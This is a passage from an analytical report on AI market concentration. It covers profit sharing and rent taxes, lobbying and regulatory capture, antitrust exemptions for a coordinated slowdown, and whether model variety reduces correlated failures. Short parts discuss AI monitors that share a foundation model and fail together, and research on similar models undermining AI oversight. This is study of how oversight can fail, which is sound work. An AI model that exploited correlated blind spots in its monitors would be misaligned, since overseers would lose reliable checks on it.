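Developers could promise to give away some of their profits. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, did this when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It capped investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for the non-profit. The cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion was reportedly 100 times the investment, so Microsoft would have received $100 billion before any further returns on that stake went to the non-profit. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to restructure as a company in which the non-profit would hold only a minority stake. A useful promise needs a threshold that profits are likely to reach, and a contract that the developer cannot rewrite when it needs more investment.

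How much profit sharing would pay people also depends on how much profit developers make. If the four developers in the 2045 scenario gave away 10% of their profits, nine billion people would receive about $4 each per year. If a monopolist made $10 trillion in profit and gave away the same share, each person would receive about $110.

A tax on economic rent would raise revenue without relying on the developer's goodwill. Economic rent is income above what a firm needs to make its investment worthwhile, including monopoly profit. In the markup example, a monopolist with $200 million in training costs would earn $1.8 billion. A 50% tax on this profit would raise $900 million without changing the price, because the same price maximises profit before and after tax. By contrast, a tax of $1 on each unit sold would raise the monopolist's price from $4 to $6.

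The tax has to allow for failed investments. Suppose a $1 billion training run has an even chance of bringing in $2.5 billion or nothing. Its expected profit is $250 million. A 50% tax on the profits of successful runs, with no deduction for failed ones, would turn this into an expected loss of $125 million, and the developer would not invest. If it could deduct failed runs in full, it would still expect to make $125 million. Governments would also have to stop companies moving profits abroad, and to tax chip makers and cloud companies if the rent went to them instead. Countries that only buy AI would need an international agreement to receive a share.

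Public shareholdings would let citizens benefit from dividends and rising share prices. A government that bought 10% of SpaceX at its June valuation would pay $264 billion, so it would gain only if the company did better than investors already expected. Buying early or receiving shares in return for public support would cost less. The fund holding the shares would also need managers independent of the competition authority, because a government that profits from a monopoly has less reason to break it up. Another remedy would be a state-owned developer, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that one would succeed because private companies already have plenty of money and compete fiercely for skilled staff.

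Guaranteed access would help customers more than people who have lost their wages. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing a rule from public utility law that requires companies to charge similar customers the same price for the same service. It could stop a developer from favouring its own products or giving selected companies early access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley. However, a monopolist could obey the rule by charging everyone the same high price, so it would also need a price limit or competing suppliers. Common technical standards would make it easier to switch suppliers. Smaller countries could also build a model jointly to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

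A regulator or court would also have to decide when a supplier may refuse a customer. OpenAI's complaint about broken contracts could be a valid reason, and a developer should be able to turn away people who plan to use its model for cyberattacks. Rulings would need to come quickly, since Cursor had only 11 weeks between OpenAI's announcement and the planned cutoff.

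## Do a few large developers shape the rules in their own favour?

Large developers do shape American AI rules, but so far they have done more to keep the rules weak than to keep competitors out. Some have also asked for permission to slow down together, which could protect their position, but antitrust officials have resisted. Developers don't all want the same rules, and in the 2026 elections they and their backers paid for opposing campaigns.

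### How capture works

Policy capture means that regulated firms obtain rules that serve them rather than the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which describes regulation as something an industry can get from politicians in exchange for votes and money. The industry might want subsidies, fixed prices or rules that keep newcomers out. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline onto America's main routes since 1938.

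Concentration makes regulatory capture easier because fewer firms share the benefit. Suppose a rule would raise an industry's profits by $1 billion a year, and getting it passed would take $20 million of lobbying. If there are four equal firms, each gains $250 million a year, so any one of them would pay for all the lobbying. If there are 100 firms, each gains $10 million a year, less than the lobbying costs, and would rather let the others pay. The public has the same problem on a larger scale. If the $1 billion comes from 340 million Americans, each loses about $3 a year, which is too little for most people to spend time opposing the rule.

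Regulators also need developers to explain the technology. In June 2026, OpenAI published a full proposal for federal AI rules the day after a White House executive order on AI, and the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Khan (2026) points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Washington was still looking for a federal approach. A company that supplies the first draft can influence the result without misleading anybody. However, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match.

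Having few developers could instead make supervision easier. A regulator with 100 inspectors could put 25 in each of four companies, but only two in each of 50. Officials can also put pressure on a handful of executives directly, and voters know whom to blame if something goes wrong. If one of four developers claims that a safety test is impossible, the regulator can ask the other three, but a full merger would leave it with no other developer for comparison.

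### Access to the president

Private conversations with President Trump seem to have changed AI policy at least twice in 2026. In May, Trump dropped a planned executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. His adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had persuaded him to do so in a last-minute call, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Trump later signed a shorter version. Sacks's firm had stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups, although the government's ethics office had required it to sell some of its AI holdings.

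The administration also considered a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers supervise themselves. The new regulator would have tested advanced models for security risks before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Trump in mid-August that he opposed it, according to a Politico report relayed by Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Sacks proposed a voluntary industry association instead, which Elon Musk supported. Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then stalled the regulator, Hindustan Times reports.

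Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. If they are right, a few executives helped block a rule that at least one large competitor would have accepted. Blocking the rule wasn't necessarily a loss for the public, because developers might have captured a regulator they paid for, but the arrangement that followed was weaker.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gold (2026) first reported, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that the accord began with a conversation between Meta's Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Huang gathered support for it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites two people familiar with the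 meeting who said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

The accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

- Technical staff monitor what the models can do, particularly in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
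- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord has no penalties or timetable, and Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The administration has since tried to make it more specific. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the task force met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor.

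The accord is a fairly clear case of capture if capture means that an industry writes its own rules. It fits less well with Stigler's picture of an industry keeping out newcomers, because nobody has to sign it to sell a model. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but neither company signed.

Small developers could find the accord hard to follow if it became compulsory. A start-up whose directors are all founders and investors would have nobody independent to put on the committee. Outside evaluation can also be expensive. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A developer with annual revenue of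 $500 million would spend 40% of it on the same service, though a smaller company would presumably need less.

Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* that the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. The accord could then become a barrier to entry, because six large companies would have written the first version of the rules for everyone else. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers had already complained in August, when the government met the leading companies and then kept a voluntary framework private, leaving companies that couldn't read it unable to prepare for it.

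### Election spending

Two networks of political committees, Leading the Future and Public First, spent most of the money that AI interests put directly into the November 2026 elections. The committees were mainly super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules instead of state laws, while Public First wants stricter oversight. The spending and results figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

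| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Anthropic gave about half of the $80 million that Public First's campaign arm raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic earned that much in about five hours in the third quarter. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that Meta set up a separate super PAC in 2025, partly to oppose state regulation. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, far more than both AI networks combined, although he has many interests besides AI.

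The number of winners is a poor measure of the money's effect, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. In the clearest contest between the two networks, it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores still lost his primary in June. In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost a seat that Republicans had expected to keep.

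Candidates don't always do what their backers want, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

Voters had also become more hostile to AI, and on election day two-thirds thought it would do society more harm than good. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes The Intercept's analysis of official records, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

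Campaign spending can still influence politicians when it doesn't change who wins. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might quietly drop a bill, and election results wouldn't show it. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, thinks the spending was meant to intimidate, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. Opponents of regulation can block most bills with 41 of the 100 senators, while supporters need 60 senators, a majority in the House and a president who will sign.

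But Leading the Future lost support by spending against Bores. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million. Because developers were competing, voters also heard a well-funded campaign for stricter rules. If one company had absorbed OpenAI and Anthropic, its leaders would have had less reason to fund both sides.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

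In his September essay on pacing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to mediate safety talks between developers, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some of them. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or output, because customers lose when rivals stop competing. An agreement to slow the development of better models might break the same rules.

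Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, responded on 15 September. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted in a legal analysis on Mondaq. In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Regulation can make it expensive to enter a market, and an exemption can let the companies already there compete less, so the combination could be worse for customers than either alone. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

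Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, also objected to a few large companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Even OpenAI did not think it needed an exemption to discuss safety. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

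Two former officials thought existing law was good enough. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that it already covers dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern.

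Their answers are more convincing about sharing information than about agreeing on the pace of development. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging technical information about cyberattacks. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could probably warn Anthropic about a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Agreeing on how much to spend on training or when to release a model would be much riskier legally. Kanter's view that safety work is already legal therefore doesn't settle whether developers may slow down together.

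The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of safety as a reason to limit competition. In 1978, it ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

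By October, the request had broadened. AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the call for an exemption as "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

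### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

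The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to the companies choosing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". To win, they would have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement and that this agreement harmed subscribers. This looks difficult, because a company can support an idea without promising to carry it out, and all four companies kept releasing models.

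The suit nevertheless shows why a developer might want more than reassurance from officials. Guidance from the FTC or the Justice Department describes which cases the agencies expect to bring, but it doesn't stop customers from suing. Courts can triple the damages in private antitrust cases. If a real slowdown reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $1 a month each, customers would lose $240 million in a year and the companies could owe $720 million.

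Antitrust class actions often take years, so this one is unlikely to settle the law soon. An exemption also looks unlikely. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety.

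A legal limit on the pace of AI development would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since each developer would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals. A merger would avoid it too, if the authorities allowed one, because a single company can decide its own pace. Strict antitrust enforcement against cooperation could therefore make a single project more attractive to people who want a slowdown.

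### Rules for large developers only

Several American rules exempt smaller developers from some or all of their requirements. Illinois SB 315 applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, has the same threshold for its strictest duties. Anthropic earned that much in less than three days in the third quarter of 2026. If large developers wanted regulation mainly to hold back newcomers, they should prefer rules that apply to everyone.

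The revenue threshold matters because many compliance costs don't depend on a developer's size. If safety reports and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. A $500 million threshold would exempt the smaller developer until its revenue reached that level, when the cost would be at most 4% of its revenue.

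A revenue threshold can also leave out dangerous models. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors might train a frontier model before it has many customers. A small company could also build a dangerous model by quickly copying the leading developers. A threshold based on capability or training compute would cover more of these cases, but the law might then apply to more small companies.

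A rule that exempts small firms can still harm competition. An article in The American Conservative compares pacing with a plan that Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. Swope wanted the government to help firms form trade associations that would keep prices high, and the plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees. Customers of those firms would have paid more despite the exemption for smaller ones. The article also suggests that the real target of new AI rules is open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's on price. A ban on publishing the weights of very capable models could hurt small companies that build on them, even if those companies were exempt from every audit.

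### Telling capture from concern

A company can gain from a safety rule and still be right that the public needs it. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American campaigns to ban Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal drink. The American Conservative uses the phrase to criticise Amodei, but the bootleggers' support for the bans didn't show that the Baptists were insincere or wrong.

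Pacing would benefit some developers financially. If OpenAI spends half of its planned $50 billion computing budget for 2026 on research and development, an agreement to cut that half by 10% would save it $2.5 billion a year. But a voluntary slowdown among the leaders would let Chinese and open-weight developers catch up, and the leaders would lose customers. A purely self-interested incumbent would therefore want a limit that also bound its followers. A developer that sincerely feared a catastrophe would want the same, because a follower's model could be just as dangerous, so we can't infer much about a developer's motives from its support for such a limit.

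A company's behaviour is evidence of its motives only if a sincere company and a self-interested one would probably behave differently. Suppose a company seems equally likely to be either, and that a sincere company would accept an exemption for small competitors 90% of the time, but a self-interested one only 30% of the time. If the company accepts, the chance that it is sincere rises from 50% to 75%. If both kinds would accept 90% of the time, the chance stays at 50%.

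Amodei's record is some evidence that he is sincere. He told the Senate in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller, that AI needed testing and auditing. Anthropic's delay in training its newest model also suggests sincerity, but its decision to drop its pledge to pause weakens the case. Even a sincere company can propose a rule that favours it, because its staff may overestimate how much their own safety methods would help others.

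Offers that are hard to explain by commercial motives would be better evidence. Developers could accept a pace set by the government without private talks about spending or release dates. They could also let a public body choose and pay their evaluators, so that Accenture, for instance, would not depend on Anthropic for its fee. If the subscribers' lawsuit goes far enough, the court could make the companies hand over internal messages about why they wanted to slow down. Messages about dangerous test results would support the companies' account, while messages about saving money or holding back open-weight competitors would support Ferguson's.

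## When does a variety of models reduce the risk of widespread failure?

A variety of models reduces the risk of widespread failure if the models fail for different reasons and serious harm occurs only when several fail together. If one failure is enough to cause serious harm, each additional model makes that harm more likely. People who disagree about model monoculture (wide reliance on one model, or on several that behave alike) often have different kinds of harm in mind.

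### One failure or many at once

Suppose five developers each sell a model that could help a terrorist design a virus, and each model has its own safeguards. The terrorist needs to get past only one developer's safeguards, so five models give them five chances. This is an any-failure case, like the one in Scher's argument from more draws.

Now suppose 100 hospitals use AI to read urgent scans, and each hospital's system is down on 1% of days. When one system fails, ambulances can take patients to other hospitals, so the worst harm occurs only in the all-fail case, when every hospital loses its system at once. If all the hospitals depend on one model, this happens on one day in 100. If their systems fail independently, even six or more are down together on only about one day in 1,900.

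Under both arrangements, an average of one hospital a day loses its system. Variety spreads these failures out, which helps when the damage grows faster than the number of failures, as it does when hospitals depend on each other for help.

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* describes a similar problem in banking. A bank that spreads its investments is less likely to fail, but if many banks spread them in the same way, they become more alike and may fail together. This is a systemic risk, one that could harm many dependent organisations at once. Likewise, each hospital in a region could sensibly buy the most reliable model, leaving the region with no working alternative if that model fails.

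The same system can involve both kinds of failure. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes railway signals around Gothenburg controlled by two separately written programs. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. A wrong green light therefore required both programs to make the same mistake, but a mistake by either one could stop the trains. If each program is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are wrong only 0.01% of the time, but they disagree nearly 2% of the time.

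That is a good trade if stopping is safe. An AI agent that makes payments could similarly wait for a person whenever a second model disagreed with it. The arrangement would work less well for a system that has to act immediately.

### The chance that two systems fail together

Let X be 1 if the first system fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the second. If each system fails with probability p, both X and Y have a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The product XY is 1 only when both systems fail, so its mean is the probability that they fail together. The correlation ρ compares this probability with the one for independent systems, p²:

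ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging gives:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both fail by coincidence, and the second is the extra chance from whatever they have in common. The table shows the results when each system has a 5% chance of failing.

| Correlation ρ | Both fail | At least one fails | Second fails if the first does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 5% |
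| 0.1 | 0.7% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.4% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 100% |

When failures are correlated, harm that requires every system to fail becomes more likely, and harm that any single failure can cause becomes less likely. At a correlation of 0.5, the two systems are more than ten times as likely to fail together as two independent systems, but the chance of total failure is still nearly half what it would be with only one system.

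A less reliable back-up can be the better choice if it fails for different reasons from the main system. If the main system has a 5% chance of failing, an independent back-up with a 20% chance of failing would reduce the chance of both failing to 1%. A back-up with a 5% chance of failing, but a correlation of 0.5 with the main system's failures, would reduce it only to 2.6%. A customer who picks the two models with the best test scores may therefore not get the pair least likely to fail together.

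Making each system more reliable also helps less when failures are correlated. If the chance of failure for each of two systems drops from 5% to 0.5%, the chance that both fail drops a hundredfold when their failures are independent, but only about tenfold when the correlation is 0.5.

Adding more systems eventually stops helping if their errors are correlated. If N monitors' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(r + (1 − r)/N). At r = 0.5, four monitors reduce the variance by 37.5%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than half. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) finds this limit in simulations of AI monitors that share a foundation model, and calls the result a defensive monoculture.

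### Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model

Monoculture can also do harm when nothing breaks down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms can use. The human evaluators make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people they hire.

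The result depends on two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either one is on average better than the second candidate in the same ranking. The firm that hires second therefore prefers a fresh ranking to a copy of its rival's.
- The firm that hires second gets a better candidate on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

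If both conditions hold, there is always some level of the algorithm's accuracy at which each firm does better using it, whatever its rival does, but social welfare would be higher if both firms used human evaluators.

The proof considers a firm whose rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, the firm prefers its own evaluator, by the first condition. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the two options are equally good for the firm. But by the second condition, the firm would do better still if both firms used human evaluators. At this accuracy, both firms are therefore worse off when both use the algorithm than when both use human evaluators. This remains true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, which is enough to make both firms choose it.

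In this example, three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to a firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 59%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
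|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $124,100 | $123,000 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,200 | $123,300 |

Each firm prefers the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it and get $123,300 each. They would have got $124,100 each if each had used its own evaluator. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, whereas a second evaluator might notice the mistake. The total is highest, at about $250,000, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own evaluator.

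The loss in this example is less than 1%, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59% and 61% of the time. Below that range, the two firms would not both choose the algorithm, and above it, sharing the algorithm is better than using two human evaluators. The loss is about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples and about 0.2% in another, which has three firms.

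Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) found in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose selfishly, social welfare is at least half of the best achievable. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) This minimum assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that a ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a bad employee can cost a firm more than they produce, sharing an algorithm can turn a total gain into a loss.

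The theorem does not apply to every way of ranking candidates. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard description of noisy rankings, sharing an algorithm affects the outcome only through the algorithm's accuracy. With 15 candidates and one pattern of errors, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

The theorem also applies only to firms that compete for the same candidates. Two hospitals that read different patients' scans aren't competing in this way, so the theorem gives them no reason to avoid using the same model. It doesn't cover sudden failures either, such as an algorithm that stops working when the economy changes. The argument that variety protects against widespread failure therefore depends on how correlated the systems are, not on this theorem.

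A shared algorithm can also harm applicants, because if it wrongly rejects someone, every firm that uses it does the same. In the 2021 model, candidates accept any offer they get, but in a real job market they also choose between firms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Peng and Garg's finding that, in markets where both sides choose, monoculture can help applicants find suitable matches but makes outcomes more variable for high-risk people.

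### Programs written separately

Software engineers have already tested whether separately developed programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and the system uses the majority answer. The method works best when the programs rarely make the same mistake.

In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program passed 200 trial cases before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

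The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One program from California failed on all 323 inputs where a program from Virginia failed, and the correlation between their failures was about 0.59.

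The students worked far apart but still made similar mistakes, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the instructions, which they had rewritten after an earlier team found ambiguities in its version.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers who assume the versions fail independently may greatly overestimate the safety of such a system, but they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. The study covers only one fairly small program.

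Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the trial cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

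Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting protected users from an unusually bad program, but it could not correct a mistake that most of the group shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among five programs on 224 programming problems. Voting raised the share of problems solved without failing any test from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and the figure was only 24% when all five programs came from one model. Programs were also more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed number, where a back-up would be most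 useful.

### Windows and CrowdStrike

A shared operating system creates similar risks on a much larger scale. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the world depended too much on Microsoft Windows. If most computers have the same flaw, one attack can disable them all. The report called on society to "break the monoculture" (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003).

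A critic in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* replied that attackers target whatever is popular, so they would attack other systems too if more people used them. This is a good objection to the idea that switching systems would end attacks, but it does not answer Geer's main point, because an attacker who wanted to disable every system would need a separate flaw in each.

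Microsoft later introduced some variety within Windows. In March 2006, it announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to make virus attacks harder, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). A single supplier can therefore give some protection against attacks that rely on identical copies, but not against a design mistake that every copy shares.

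A faulty update, not an attacker, caused the failure of July 2024. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on many companies' computers, sent out the update, which was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash mainly to a mismatch in the number of inputs the software handled. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

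A small share of all computers can do a large share of the important work, so market share can be a poor guide to how much harm a failure would cause. The same could be true of an AI model that had few users but ran hospitals or power networks.

Variety limited the damage. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. But other companies' Macs did not help an airline whose check-in desks all ran Windows and CrowdStrike, because a different system helps in an emergency only if it can take over the same work.

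CrowdStrike could also have limited the damage without more variety. If it had sent the update to 1% of the computers first and waited for reports, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A developer that serves one model to everyone could likewise introduce changes gradually. A gradual release can catch faults that appear quickly, but not a hidden weakness that an attacker discovers a year later.

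### The costs of variety

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that producing N independent versions of a program costs about N times as much as producing one, though language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Each additional frontier model is still expensive to train.

When testing money is limited, having more systems also leaves less of it for each. Suppose a developer could either test one model thoroughly enough to reduce its error rate to 1%, or test two models half as thoroughly and leave each with an error rate of 2%. The chance that both models fail on the same task is 0.04% if their errors are independent, but it rises to 1% at a correlation of about 0.49. Above that correlation, the single model is safer even if harm occurs only when both of the two models fail. If one failure is enough to cause harm, the single model is safer at any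 correlation, and the chance that at least one of two independent models fails is nearly 4%.

Spreading training data across several models has a similar drawback, because each model sees less of it. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed set of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then repeatedly retrained them on their combined output. A single model predicted real text best at first, but four models did best on average over ten rounds of retraining, because variety slowed the build-up of errors. The main experiments used models with about 125 million parameters, so the best number of models for frontier developers could be very different.

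Each additional system also has to be secured. A second AI supplier helps protect a bank against an outage, but the bank may have to give both suppliers access to customers' records. This would increase the risk to customers' privacy, because a leak at either supplier would expose the records.

Repairs can also take longer when several models have the same weakness, because each developer has to find it in its own model, fix it and test the result. If a repair is equally likely to take any length of time from one to ten days, one developer would need 5.5 days on average, but the slowest of five would need an average of 8.5. This delay matters most when an attacker can use whichever model is still unrepaired. If only one model has the weakness, customers can switch to another while they wait.

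The mechanism that combines several systems can also fail. Suppose three programs are each wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote reduces the error rate to 0.03%, but if the software that counts the votes also fails 1% of the time, the combined system is slightly less reliable than one program.

These costs are easiest to justify for essential services that can switch between suppliers and would suffer more from an outage than from an occasional mistake. The back-up still needs a low correlation with the main model, and buying it from another company doesn't guarantee that. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies can be more correlated than two weaker ones from the same company.

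## Are today's leading models different enough for variety to help?

Leading models from different companies are different enough to protect customers against an outage or a ban, but they protect much less against mistakes. They often give the same wrong answers, and in several studies the most accurate models were the most alike. Researchers still disagree about how much of this comes from the models and how much from the questions.

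### Agreement and chance

Two good models often agree because both are usually right. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, and each question has four options. If their errors are independent, both are right on about 64 questions and both are wrong on about four. When both are wrong, they pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time. We should therefore expect them to agree on about 65 questions. If they agree on 75, their accuracy alone doesn't explain the extra agreement.

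Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, turned this comparison into a measure of similarity:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, κ is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. Independent models would score 0, and models that agree less than independent ones would score below 0. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options count as agreeing almost as much as two that narrowly prefer the same one.

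### Shared wrong answers

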